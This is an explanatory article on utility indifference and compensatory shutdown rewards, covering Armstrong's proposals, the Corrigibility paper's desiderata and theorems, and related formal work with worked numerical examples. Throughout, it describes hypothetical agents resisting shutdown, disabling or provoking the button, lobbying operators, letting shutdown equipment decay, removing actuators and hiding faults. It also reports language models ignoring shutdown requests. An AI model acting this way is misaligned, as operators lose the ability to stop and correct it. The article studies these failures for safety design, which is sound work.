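# Paying an agent for being shut down: compensatory rewards in utility indifference and how agents exploit them

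## What problem is a payment for shutdown meant to solve?

Utility indifference is a proposed method for designing an artificial agent that neither resists nor seeks its own shutdown. The designer adds a compensatory reward to the agent's utility function, so that if the operators shut the agent down, it receives as much value as it could have expected from continuing to run. Stuart Armstrong proposed the idea in 2010 at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. In 2015, he and three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a formal version and described its defects. Later work has largely adopted their terminology.

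The idea assumes expected utility theory. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent seldom knows which outcome an action will bring about, so it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility, and an expected utility maximiser takes the action with the largest sum. An agent that acts more than once needs a policy, which is a rule that specifies what it does after each possible history. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call a policy optimal if it maximises expected utility. An agent can also build other agents or start automatic systems, which are its subagents. For example, a program that it writes to operate a crane is a subagent.

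### Resistance without a drive to survive

A maximiser will usually resist shutdown, even though nothing in its definition mentions survival. Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions. An unplugged robot wins no games, so being unplugged has low utility, and the robot prefers plans that keep it plugged in. Stuart Russell's version is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the same point about an agent that manufactures paperclips, which has no independent goal of survival but expects fewer paperclips if it is off.

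A designer who controls the source code could add a routine that halts the agent at the press of a button. This is enough for simple machines, but not for an agent that can modify itself. A program that searches for ways to make paperclips, and correctly models how the routine affects future paperclips, will find that deleting the routine produces more of them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, also reject subtracting utility for acts such as deceiving the operators or blocking the button. The agent would still gain by changing what its programmers believe, so the penalty only leads it to look for methods that the definition of deception doesn't cover. The paper compares the penalty to a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns the bread. It is better to remove the incentive by changing what the agent's utility function rewards.

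Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the argument that agents will resist shutdown proves as much as its users want. Self-preservation may serve a given goal, but an agent can have several goals, and respect for human wishes may be one of them. A request to stop is also evidence that continuing would do harm, which would matter to an agent that cares about harm. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it has found on the pavement, but it drops the food when told to. These are fair objections to Thorstad's target, the claim that shutdown will fail on the way to an existential catastrophe. They are weaker against the design problem, which assumes that the programmers may have got the utility function wrong. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that maximises the internal satisfaction of all humans, whose programmers trust that they can correct it by voicing their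 own dissatisfaction. The agent would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist being turned off, because that would end the drugging. An agent will respond to a shutdown request as Thorstad describes only if the part of its utility function that deals with human wishes is sound, and that may be the part that needs correcting.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran 63,000 tests on seven current language models. The models failed to comply with a shutdown request in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the set of tasks, and sometimes gave the task's priority as their reason.

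### The three-step model

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. Such an agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves their control as it builds new systems or rewrites itself. They chose to study shutdown, the crudest form of correction, because it shows the difficulties in a simple setting. The shutdown button is a toy model of correction in general, and they stress that they do not expect to use their techniques to install buttons in real machines.

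The model has three steps. The agent takes a first action. The programmers then press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation that tells it which they did and may tell it other things. Finally, the agent takes a second action, which may or may not amount to shutting down. A policy consists of a first action and a second action for every possible observation. The agent finds its policy by working backwards. For each first action and observation, it picks the second action with the highest utility. It then picks the first action with the highest expected utility, given what it will do later. The probability of a press depends on the first action. The agent can make a press less likely by cutting the button's wire or charming the programmers, and it has a reason to do so if it expects less utility after a press than after no press.

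The design combines two utility functions. Normal utility, U_N, is the programmers' first attempt at writing down their goals, which nobody should trust fully. Shutdown utility, U_S, rewards shutting down safely. The simplest combination applies U_N in the no-press branch and U_S in the press branch. Soares and colleagues take U_S as given and admit that this is unrealistic. For example, it is unclear whether an agent halfway through putting up a building should stop all the heavy machinery at once, perhaps endangering people nearby, or take down what it has built, which would keep parts of it running for days.

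They then list five desiderata for the combined utility function:

1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. It gives the agent an incentive to build subagents and successors only in so far as these also obey shutdown commands.
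5. Otherwise, the agent maximises normal utility.

In 2015 they knew of no design that met all five desiderata, and later writers have not agreed on the list. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for three things: the agent shuts down when the button is pressed, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This leaves out desideratum 4. Carey and Everitt in effect keep it, because their model counts an agent as shut down only if any subagents have shut down too. They also separate the decision to obey from the shutdown itself, since an agent may decide to obey and still fail to shut down because it earlier built something that won't stop. Thorstad would drop desideratum 3, arguing that an agent does nothing wrong if it encourages its own shutdown before a catastrophe. But the desideratum is meant for a different case, in which the agent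 wants the button pressed because of the payment it will receive.

### Why a fixed payment fails

Suppose an agent's operators will press the shutdown button with probability 0.4 if the agent ignores the button and does its work. Normal utility is 10 if they do not press it, and shutdown utility is 2 if they do. Ignoring the button therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. The agent can also disable the button, which reduces its normal utility by 1 but guarantees it the remaining 9. It therefore disables the button, so the design violates desideratum 2.

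Raising the payment for shutdown is the natural remedy, but it can give the agent a reason to get the button pressed. Adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change the preferences it expresses, so the programmers can raise all of U_S without changing how the agent behaves after a press. Doing so does, however, make the press branch more attractive relative to the no-press branch. With a payment of 20, ignoring the button is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, while ensuring a press is worth 20. An agent that cannot reach the button may do something alarming so that its operators press it. Soares and colleagues regard this as potentially very dangerous, since the button is meant to stop harmful behaviour and the payment would reward the agent for threatening it.

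Their first two theorems put this in general terms. Theorem 1 concerns an action that costs some normal utility but lowers the probability of a press: there is always a threshold such that, if the payment lies below it, the agent prefers that action to the default. Write v_N for the value of a first action by normal utility given no press, χ for the cost of the manipulation, and δ for the probability of a press that it removes. By manipulating, the agent swaps a chance δ of the payment for a chance δ of v_N(disable), and it bears the cost χ in the cases where no press was coming anyway. The two sides balance at

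threshold = v_N(disable) − P(no press if ignored) × χ / δ = 9 − 0.6 × 1 / 0.4 = 7.5.

Theorem 2 is the mirror image. For any costly action that makes a press more likely there is a payment above which the agent prefers it, and in the example, where the agent can force a press with certainty, that happens above 10. (If the attempt succeeded only nine times in ten and cost 1 in normal utility, the figure would be 10.2.)

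| Fixed payment | Ignore the button | Disable it | Force a press | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 9 | 2 | disables the button |
| 8 | 9.2 | 9 | 8 | ignores the button |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 | ignores it or forces a press |
| 20 | 14 | 9 | 20 | forces a press |

Neither theorem is specifically about manipulation. Theorem 1 also describes actions that have nothing wrong with them. For example, an agent might take extra trouble to make a subagent obedient, which might reassure its operators and make them less likely to press the button. Soares and colleagues claim only that some manipulative actions have the same form, and that a badly chosen payment rewards them.

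As the row for a payment of 8 shows, a fixed payment can keep this agent from manipulating the button, and any value between 7.5 and 10 does so. Soares and colleagues propose the most normal utility that the agent can obtain without a press, here 10, and add that a value near it may suffice as long as manipulation carries a large utility penalty. The range of workable payments narrows as that penalty shrinks. If disabling the button takes 0.1 from the agent's utility instead of 1, the lower limit rises from 7.5 to 9.75. A capable agent can presumably find ways to manipulate the button with only a small penalty.

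The margin can also change a great deal while the agent runs, and the programmers may not know in advance how much normal utility it will be able to obtain. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that wins the lottery. If the win raises the value of carrying on from 10 to 100 while the payment stays at 10, ignoring the button is worth 64 and disabling it is worth 99, so the agent prevents shutdown. If a run of bad luck lowers the value of carrying on to 4, with the same payment, ignoring the button is worth 6.4 and forcing a press is worth 10, so the agent seeks shutdown.

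Thornley shows that the difficulty arises even for agents that are not strict expected utility maximisers. His First Theorem needs only weaker conditions, including that the agent has transitive preferences and thinks at least one step ahead. Under these conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects if the button is not pressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause one. His Second Theorem limits how often an agent can be indifferent between the two. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it may discover from 0 to 5 of them in either a short run that ends in an early shutdown or a long run. If it prefers more facts to fewer within each kind of run, and can compare every pair of prospects, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairings of a short run with a long one. A fixed payment for shutdown is similarly limited,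 since it can equal only one value of carrying on. The Third Theorem shows that an agent with even a little patience will in some cases give up utility early on to control the button later, and that the more patient it is, the more it will give up.

One of Thornley's conditions is that the agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what other options are available. A payment that varies with what the agent could otherwise have had breaks this condition, so the theorems do not apply.

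### An AI guarded by explosives

The varying payment goes back to Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). Armstrong imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands. A person sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow the AI up at the slightest hint of defection. This is little protection against a very intelligent AI, which need only take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before carrying out the rest of its plan.

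Now suppose that the AI is indifferent to whether the explosives go off, because it values its own destruction as much as a successful defection. It then gains nothing by securing the explosives, and a plan without that step is simpler and less likely to fail. Indifference does not make the AI any better disposed toward humans, but if it ever defects, humans will most likely still control the explosives and the guard will be able to use them.

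Armstrong proposes producing such indifference by adjusting the AI's utility function without having to understand it. The more direct method would be to find the utility the AI attaches to defection and assign the same number to the explosion, but he points out that anyone who could find that number would set it to zero or minus infinity and would not need explosives. His filter instead shifts the utilities of the worlds in which a certain event occurs until their average equals that of the worlds with the same history in which it does not occur. He recommends using a random event, such as a quantum measurement, wired to the detonator.

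In the forum discussion *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a commenter objected to the explosives example because the guard could also telephone for help or press another button, so an AI indifferent to the explosives would still feign cooperation until it could survive every other countermeasure. The reply was that the example was indeed not ideal, but that the AI might at least spend time on the other countermeasures first, and that indifference could have better uses.

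Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, adapted the idea to agents whose values their programmers want to update, so that the agent would neither block nor encourage the change. *Corrigibility* applies it to the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues add a compensation term to the shutdown utility, whereas the 2010 report shifted the utility of worlds with an explosion. The term depends on the agent's first action and makes the outcome where the button is pressed worth exactly as much to the agent as the outcome where it isn't.

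## How is the payment calculated, and what does it achieve?

When programmers build an agent, they can't know how much it will stand to lose from a shutdown, so the payment has to come from a formula. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with a simulated car factory. The agent in charge builds ten cars per time step. A petrol car earns it a reward of 2 until the public presses a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. The public presses the button after six steps if the agent doesn't lobby. The agent can give up one car per step to lobby for an earlier or a later press, and it chooses to lobby for a later one.

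Holtman then varies the reward for electric cars built after the press. At 1.5 the agent still lobbies for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier press. At exactly 2, the reward for a petrol car before the press, it builds cars for six steps and doesn't lobby. A designer would have to put this figure into the reward function before starting the agent. If people chose it at the time of the press, the agent would lobby them about the figure instead. Holtman credits the solution to Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), in which the agent calculates the balancing amount itself when the press comes.

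### Bonus and penalty

Soares and colleagues write the compensation term as f(a₁), where a₁ is the agent's first action in the three-step model. Their combined utility function is:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does

They want the two branches to have the same expected value after every first action:

E[U_N | no press; a₁] = E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁)

Here E[U_S | press; a₁] is the average shutdown utility over the futures in which the agent takes a₁ and a press follows. Call it v_S(a₁), by analogy with v_N(a₁), the value of the action by normal utility given no press. Rearranging the equation gives the compensation term:

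f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁] = v_N(a₁) − v_S(a₁)

In the example from the previous section, an agent that ignores the button gets 10 under its normal utility function if no one presses it, and 2 under its shutdown utility function if someone does. The compensation term is therefore 10 − 2 = 8, which makes the press branch worth 2 + 8 = 10.

The term's bonus, v_N, gives the agent the reward it would have earned without a press, so it has no reason to prevent one. The penalty, −v_S, subtracts the reward the agent expects to earn by shutting down, so it has no reason to cause a press.

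Neither the penalty nor the bonus is enough alone. With only the penalty, the press branch is worth 2 − 2 = 0. Ignoring the button is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the agent does better by disabling it, which is worth a certain 9. With only the bonus, the press branch is worth 12, so the agent has a reason to get the button pressed. Suppose it can stage an alarming stunt that lowers its normal utility by 0.5 and provokes a press nine times in ten. The stunt is worth 0.1 × 9.5 + 0.9 × (2 + 9.5) = 11.3, while ignoring the button is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 12 = 10.8.

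With the penalty, the programmers also no longer have to choose the overall level of shutdown utility, the choice that made a fixed payment so fragile. If they add 100 to every value of U_S, then v_S rises by 100, f falls by 100, and the value of the press branch doesn't change.

One can calculate f even though its definition looks circular. The calculation requires v_S, which depends on what the agent will do after a press, and after a press the agent does whatever maximises U, which contains f. But by the time the agent chooses its second action, the first is in the past, so f(a₁) is a constant. Adding a constant, such as 8, to every option does not change which option is best. The agent therefore chooses the option with the highest shutdown utility, which one can find without knowing f.

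Carey and Everitt write the method as an algorithm in this order. It first finds the best second decision with no payment, then uses that decision to calculate f, and only then optimises with the payment included. (The last line of their printed algorithm adds f to normal utility instead of shutdown utility, apparently by mistake.)

### What the agent ends up maximising

Let p be the probability of a press after the agent takes a₁. The total expected utility of the action is then

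E[U; a₁] = (1 − p) × v_N(a₁) + p × (v_S(a₁) + f(a₁))

Since f is v_N − v_S, the second bracket reduces to v_N, and the sum becomes (1 − p) × v_N + p × v_N. Therefore

E[U; a₁] = v_N(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁]

Everything the payment achieves, and most of what later goes wrong, follows from this identity. It does not contain the probability p, so the agent gains nothing merely by making a press more or less likely. It does not contain v_S either, so before a press the agent places no value on being able to shut down properly and will let its shutdown mechanism decay. It still includes the condition "no press", so the agent can gain by arranging for presses to coincide with bad luck, which is a form of managing the news.

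The table applies the formula to the example. It assumes that disabling the button leaves one chance in a thousand of a press.

| First action | Chance of a press | v_N | v_S | f | Total expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the button | 0.4 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Disable it | 0.001 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Stage the stunt | 0.9 | 9.5 | 2 | 7.5 | 9.5 |

The agent leaves the button alone. Its bonus depends on the action it actually took, so disabling the button also reduces the bonus, and the agent loses reward in both branches. When manipulation involved only a small loss, fewer fixed payments worked, but here any loss is enough to deter the agent. If disabling the button reduces reward by 0.001, that action is worth 9.999, which is less than the 10 for leaving the button alone.

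The formula works only if a press and no press are both possible. If disabling the button rules out a press, f is undefined, but this does little harm because the agent would never receive it. A stunt that is certain to get the button pressed is a bigger problem, because its value depends on normal utility in a no-press branch that has probability zero, and the formula doesn't define that utility. Holtman devotes an appendix to such cases.

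An agent has no reason to leave the button alone if interfering with it loses no reward or gains some. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines an AI system that has a 10 per cent chance of having a sign error in its reward function. Its operators can order a shutdown only in a certain state, and the system can take a route that avoids it. If the system shuts down, it receives the reward it would have expected from continuing from that state.

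If the detour leaves the system slightly worse off, the system enters the state and obeys, and the operators can secure an average reward of 0.9. If the detour brings a small gain, perhaps because the system can put the button's parts to some other use, the system avoids the state. No strategy then gives the operators a positive expected reward, since they lose 50 in 5 per cent of cases. Carey calls this version of the payment very naive, but the collapse identity leads to the same result, because an agent that maximises normal utility conditional on the button not being pressed will take any detour that yields slightly more of it.

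Carey also considers keeping the system exactly indifferent between shutting down and avoiding shutdown. Its choice would then often be undefined. The system could let a human break the ties, but it would have to defer to the human in every state where it could shut down, and there would be little point in making it autonomous.

### Which desiderata the design meets

Soares and colleagues state in three theorems what the compensation term f achieves. By Theorem 3, an agent that observes a press chooses its second action exactly as a maximiser of shutdown utility would, because f is constant by then. The agent therefore has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button, which is desideratum 1.

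The agent prefers whichever of two first actions has the higher v_N (Theorem 4). It will therefore not give up any normal utility to change the probability of a press. This removes the incentives described in Theorems 1 and 2.

Soares and colleagues deny that the design also meets desiderata 2 and 3, which forbid incentives to prevent or cause a press. Theorem 4 covers manipulation that lowers normal utility, but an agent that manages the news raises v_N by its manipulation, and the theorem then implies that it will go ahead.

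By Theorem 5, the agent chooses its first action exactly as a maximiser of normal utility would if it believed that nobody would press the button. If nobody does press it, the agent then maximises normal utility in its second action. This meets desideratum 5, that the agent otherwise maximises normal utility, although Soares and colleagues add that it does so only under a suitable reading and partly in an undesirable way. They say the design fails desideratum 4 entirely, because it gives the agent no incentive to make its subagents obey shutdown commands.

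The word "believed" in Theorem 5 describes only how the agent behaves. An agent that ignores the button in the example still predicts a press with probability 0.4. Armstrong considered giving an AI the actual belief that nobody will ever press its off button. He rejected the idea because "the button will never be pushed" is hard to define in basic terms, and because a false belief in a system that may be superintelligent could have unpredictable and dangerous effects. Changing the agent's values instead leaves its beliefs about the world accurate.

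The five desiderata are still a common standard. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) claims to meet all but the fourth, and offers an extension to address that one.

The theorems concern the agent's incentives and leave open whether its operators are better off. Carey and Everitt take up this question. They call a human vigilant if he or she requests shutdown whenever letting the agent continue has a lower expected utility than stopping it. Utility indifference, combined with a large enough penalty for failing to shut down, then produces an agent that keeps its human vigilant, obeys every request that actually arises, and can be shut down without leaving the human below a neutral level of utility. The result needs four assumptions:

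1. If the agent maximises normal utility as though no shutdown request will come, the human remains vigilant.
2. After acting in this way, the agent is still able to shut down, along with any subagents.
3. Under every policy, both a request and the absence of one have positive probability.
4. Under every policy, shutting the agent down leaves the human's expected utility at or above the neutral level.

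The first two assumptions are demanding because they take for granted what the operators would most want the design to secure, that the human stays informed and the shutdown mechanism survives. Carey and Everitt's running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The payment removes its motive to manipulate the user to escape shutdown, but it does not prevent manipulation that keeps the user talking. A user manipulated in this way may not notice when it is time to stop.

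### Corrective rewards

The three-step model scores a whole course of events once. Many artificial agents instead collect rewards over a long series of steps, and their designers may want to replace the reward function partway through. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017, revised 2018) adapts the payment to this setting.

Their agent follows a reward function R up to time t and a different one, R′, afterwards. Just after t it receives a single extra payment, the corrective reward. In the general version (Definition 15), this is the agent's estimate of the future reward it would have received under its old policy and R, minus its estimate of what it will receive under the new policy and R′. Definition 16 is for an agent that maximises expected reward and has an accurate model of its world:

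C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, π_A, h)

The history h is the record of the agent's observations and actions up to the switch. V*(R, h) is the most the agent could still have expected under the old reward function, and V(R′, π_A, h) is what it expects under the new one by following its own policy, π_A. These two terms correspond to the 2015 bonus and penalty, respectively. The bonus here is based on how the agent would have continued from the history it has actually reached, whereas the 2015 bonus averages over the futures in which no press occurs.

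Theorem 17 guarantees that up to and including time t, the agent's policy is optimal for R, and that after t it is optimal for R′. The second half is easy to see. Once the agent has received C, nothing it does can change the amount, so only R′ matters. Before the switch, the agent expects to receive

V(R′) + average of V*(R, h) − average of V(R′, π_A, h)

where the averages run over the histories it may have reached by the time of the switch. What the agent now expects to earn by R′ equals the average of what it will expect at the switch, so the first and last terms cancel. Only the average of V*(R, h) remains. That is the value, by the old reward function, of acting as the agent does until the switch and then acting as well as possible for R. The agent makes this as large as it can by pursuing R from the start. This is the same collapse as in the 2015 design.

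Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the theorem with a robot at a concert. At the door it decides who receives a wristband marked "18 and over", and later it serves drinks at the bar. Half the visitors are old enough to drink, and a visitor's appearance indicates this correctly two times in three. The robot loses 1 if it asks for identification. Human staff check one visitor in a hundred, and if the robot has made a mistake, they correct it and the robot loses 1. At the bar it earns 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without.

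A robot that maximises the sum of these rewards gives every visitor a wristband. This earns it an average of 0.99 per visitor, compared with about 0.50 for deciding by appearance, because every wristband leads to a future sale.

Now suppose the robot switches from the door reward to the bar reward after its first decision and receives the corrective reward. A visitor with a wristband is worth 1 to it at the bar, but the corrective reward subtracts that 1 at the switch, so only the possible penalty at the door affects its first decision. That penalty averages 1/200 per visitor if the robot gives wristbands to everyone and 1/300 if it goes by appearance, so it goes by appearance. At the bar it still serves anyone with a wristband.

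The size of C depends on the agent's own policy and expectations, so C is not an ordinary reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke call R′ + C a pseudo-reward and warn that it is unstable, because an agent that deleted C would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They suggest subtracting only (1 − ε) times the value of R′, for some small ε. Before the switch, the agent would then maximise the old reward plus ε times the new one, so it would care slightly about how well it will do afterwards. They think such an agent would probably still behave as Theorem 17 describes, but they do not prove it.

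Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, observes that all these payments have the same form, V(R₀|π₀) − V(R₁|π₁), which is the value of the old reward function under the old policy minus the value of the new reward function under the new policy. The payment can be zero. If operators interrupt an off-policy learner by changing what it does for a while without changing its rewards, the two terms are equal because its value estimates don't depend on the policy it is following, so no payment is necessary. For agents that do need a payment, one based on learned values will include any errors in those values.

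### A correction for every partial history

In the three-step model, one compensation term per first action is enough because the agent learns whether the button was pressed in the same observation as everything else. It can never act on new information while a press is still uncertain. An agent that operates for longer will often be able to do so.

Suppose the agent in the running example learns halfway through its work whether carrying on is worth 16 or 4. The two values are equally likely, so the average is 10. If the agent calculates f at the outset, it gets 8, which makes a press worth 10. The two branches are equal at that point, but once the news arrives, the payment works no better than a fixed one. As with the lottery win and the run of bad luck in the previous section, the agent disables the button after good news and tries to get it pressed after bad news, this time by staging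 the stunt.

The remedy is to recalculate f after the news, which gives 14 in the good case and 2 in the bad one. Both branches are then worth 16 in the good case and 4 in the bad one, so the agent leaves the button alone either way. Soares and colleagues mention in a footnote that with many actions and observations, f needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history, meaning every possible sequence of actions and observations so far. With two possible actions and two possible observations per step, ten steps produce more than a million of these histories, so programmers can supply only a rule for calculating the corrections.

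The agent must also account for these later corrections from the start. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an agent that does not will be dynamically inconsistent, because it will disapprove of its future self for using a different value of f. An agent that can modify itself might act on that disapproval. Programmers can avoid this conflict by writing the whole schedule of recalculated payments into the utility function. But the agent then foresees that anything that worsens its performance after a press will also increase its payment, and it behaves as though normal utility were its entire utility function. The collapse identity now holds after every partial history.

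Armstrong deals with repeated changes of goal by keeping a running total. When the agent switches from a utility function u to another, v, its overall utility becomes

U = v − E(v | the switch succeeds) + E(u | the switch fails) + the constants from earlier switches

Each switch leaves the agent's expected utility unchanged, and after any number of switches it still equals that of an agent that had kept its original utility function throughout.

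Before each switch, such an agent plans as though it will keep its current goal, even when it knows that it will not. Armstrong proves a lemma about this. Suppose the agent can gain 5 units of u by acting now or 6 by acting later, and it knows that its goal will change to v in the meantime. It decides to wait, but when the time comes it no longer cares about u, so it never acts.

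## Why does the agent let its shutdown mechanism fail?

Before a press, an agent with a compensation term plans as though nobody will ever press the button, so it has no use for equipment that works only after a press, including its own shutdown mechanism. For shutdown to work, the signal must reach the agent, its code must respond, its motors must stop and its subagents must obey. Somebody has to build and maintain all this. Often only the agent can, and the compensation term gives it no reason to.

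### Machines that ignore the button

Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is starting a construction project and will write new software to control all the heavy machinery. It can write the software so that the machines halt safely when somebody presses the shutdown button, but the extra code takes time and computing power that the agent could use for building. The agent will leave this code out, however little time and computing power it would take.

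Theorem 6 puts the result in general terms. Suppose that one first action, the careless one, is better by normal utility, and another, the careful one, is better by shutdown utility:

ε = v_N(careless) − v_N(careful) > 0

δ = v_S(careful) − v_S(careless) > 0

The agent then takes the careless action, no matter how small ε is or how large δ is. By Theorem 4, it ranks first actions by v_N alone, and δ is a difference in v_S.

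Suppose the careful build lowers the agent's normal utility by 0.01. If somebody presses the button after a careful build, the machines stop and shutdown utility is 2. If somebody presses it after a careless build, the machines keep digging and lifting with nobody in charge, and shutdown utility is −1000. The probability of a press is 0.4, as before.

| | Careless build | Careful build |
|---|---|---|
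| Normal utility given no press, v_N | 10 | 9.99 |
| Shutdown utility given a press, v_S | −1000 | 2 |
| Compensation term, f = v_N − v_S | 1010 | 7.99 |
| Value of the press branch, v_S + f | 10 | 9.99 |
| Expected utility with compensation | 10 | 9.99 |
| Expected utility without compensation | −394 | 6.794 |

Without compensation, the careless build is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−1000) = −394, and the careful build is worth 0.6 × 9.99 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.794. An uncompensated agent would choose the careless build only if the probability of a press were below about one in 100,000, whereas the compensated agent chooses it at any probability below 1.

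The uncompensated agent is not a design to copy, because it would rather disable the button than do either build with the button working. But Arbital's *Utility indifference* points out that it has one good property. It wants to be able to shut down if the button is pressed, so one would expect it to write a shutdown function if its code had none. Adding the compensation term removes this incentive.

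By Theorem 3, the agent still does everything it can to shut down when the button is pressed on the careless site, so the design satisfies desideratum 1. But the machines do not respond to the signal, so the cranes keep moving and the best result the agent can reach is −1000.

Better utility functions would not have prevented this. In Soares and colleagues' simplest model, shutdown utility depends only on whether the agent's last action is a shutdown, so an agent that halted its own program would get full shutdown utility on either site. They drop this simplification when they introduce the compensation term, so that shutdown utility can also depend on the results of the first action. In the example it does, and it rates the careless build 1002 lower than the careful one, but this does not change the agent's choice.

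Including concern for the workers on the site in normal utility does not help either. The agent evaluates normal utility assuming that nobody presses the button, so it counts no injuries from machines ignoring a press. Programmers could add an explicit penalty for machines without a working button, which would count even under this assumption, but it would have the same loopholes as the other penalties that Soares and colleagues reject.

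### How the payment hides the damage

Choosing the careless build over the careful one raises the bonus part of f, v_N, by only 0.01, but it raises the penalty part, −v_S, by 1002, from −2 to +1000. That increase exactly offsets the 1002 drop in shutdown utility that the careless build causes. The agent also receives the extra 0.01 of bonus, so it counts the careless build as a gain even in the branch where somebody shuts it down.

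Leaving out each part in turn confirms this. With only the penalty, a press is worth 0 after either build, and the agent chooses the careless build because it is worth 6, while the careful one is worth 5.994. With only the bonus, the careless build is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−1000 + 10) = −390 and the careful one 0.6 × 9.99 + 0.4 × (2 + 9.99) = 10.79, so the agent builds carefully. But the designer can't simply remove the penalty, because the agent would then stage stunts to get the button pressed.

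Increasing the penalty for runaway machinery doesn't work either. If the programmers rate it at minus one million, f becomes 1,000,010 and the careless build is still worth 10, because f cancels out a penalty of any size in the first decision. The large penalty for failing to shut down in Carey and Everitt's proof affects only the second decision, where it makes an agent that can shut down do so. They therefore have to assume that the agent remains able to shut down.

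### The minus sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, two of the co-authors of *Corrigibility*, have a related argument against the version of indifference in Armstrong's 2010 report. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes that version as adding an offset, θ, to shutdown utility:

θ = the highest expected normal utility the agent can obtain − the highest expected shutdown utility it can obtain

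This differs from f, which compares averages over the press and no-press branches after a particular first action. But both expressions subtract shutdown utility, and Arbital's advice is to "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". A maximiser can raise its total by lowering a quantity that it subtracts, so it has an incentive to do so.

The argument concerns an agent that makes several choices in sequence, so its current choice affects later values of θ. Its programmers can handle those later values in two ways, each with a serious defect.

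Designers can have the agent judge every future by the current value of θ. At the start of the building project, the highest achievable normal utility is 10 and the highest achievable shutdown utility is 2, so θ is 8. The careful build is then worth 0.6 × 9.99 + 0.4 × (2 + 8) = 9.994, while the careless one is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−1000 + 8) = −390.8. The agent builds carefully because θ no longer increases to compensate for the damage.

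The agent disagrees with its later self about θ. In the earlier example, the agent learns halfway through its work whether carrying on is worth 16 or 4. After good news, its later self recalculates θ as 14 and leaves the button alone, but the earlier self still uses 8. By the earlier self's calculation, leaving the button alone after good news is worth 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 10 = 13.6 and disabling it is worth 15, so it expects its later self to make a mistake. After bad news, it would want its later self to stage the stunt, which it values at 9.35, compared with 6.4 for leaving the button alone.

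An agent that can rewrite its own code could end this dynamic inconsistency by permanently setting θ to 8, but the offset would then become a fixed payment again.

The programmers can instead write the recalculations into the utility function, so that the agent judges each future by the θ it will have then. This removes the disagreement, but the agent now foresees that θ will be 10 − (−1000) = 1010 after a careless build, so it again compares 10 for a careless build with 9.99 for a careful one.

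Recalculating the offset keeps an agent indifferent as its prospects change, but if the agent takes the recalculation into account, the offset also compensates it for any damage to its shutdown performance. The failure in Theorem 6 therefore doesn't depend on the three-step model or on conditioning on a press. The agent is merely careless only if the compensation is exact. If the agent overestimated the subtracted term by 1 per cent, a press after the careless build would be worth −1000 + 10 + 1010 = 20, and wrecking the shutdown mechanism would benefit the agent in itself.

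*Indifference utility functions*, a short note in which Armstrong restates his method in terms of utilities, has the same minus sign. If somebody presses the button and the agent's utility function successfully changes from u to v, the agent receives v plus a compensatory reward from which the expected value of v has been subtracted. This cancels v in expectation, so before a press the agent is indifferent to how well it will do by v and to whether the equipment for doing well exists.

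### Neglect, removal and deletion

Under this design, a shutdown mechanism can fail in three ways, which differ in what the agent has to do and how its operators can respond.

The mildest case is neglect. Suppose the receiver for the stop signal corrodes, and replacing it would lower the agent's normal utility by 0.01. The agent gains nothing from replacing it, so it leaves the corroded receiver in place. Carey and Everitt describe the equipment at risk as apparatus that the agent uses only during shutdown, such as a radio receiver that picks up only the stop signal. The brakes on a crane are fairly safe from neglect because the crane also uses them between lifts.

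Operators can make up for the agent's neglect by maintaining the shutdown mechanism themselves, if they know about the fault. A corrigible agent, as Soares and colleagues define it, would at least tell its programmers that a safety measure had broken. The compensated agent has no reason to spend effort on reporting it. It may even have a reason to keep quiet, since a repair that takes a crane out of service for an hour delays construction.

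Removing the shutdown mechanism is worse than letting it fail, because the agent disables something that works. A small gain is enough to motivate this. For example, the halting code may occupy memory that the agent could use for planning. Carey points out that the detour in his game can also represent removing the actuators that the system would need to shut down. If removing them brings a small gain, the system does so and becomes, in effect, a successor that nobody can stop. He concludes that the simple form of utility indifference he tested does not make a system preserve its shutdown properties in subagents. Yudkowsky and Fallenstein's argument similarly implies that a self-modifying software agent will not retain its shutdown function, because the offset compensates it for the disaster that follows if somebody presses the button.

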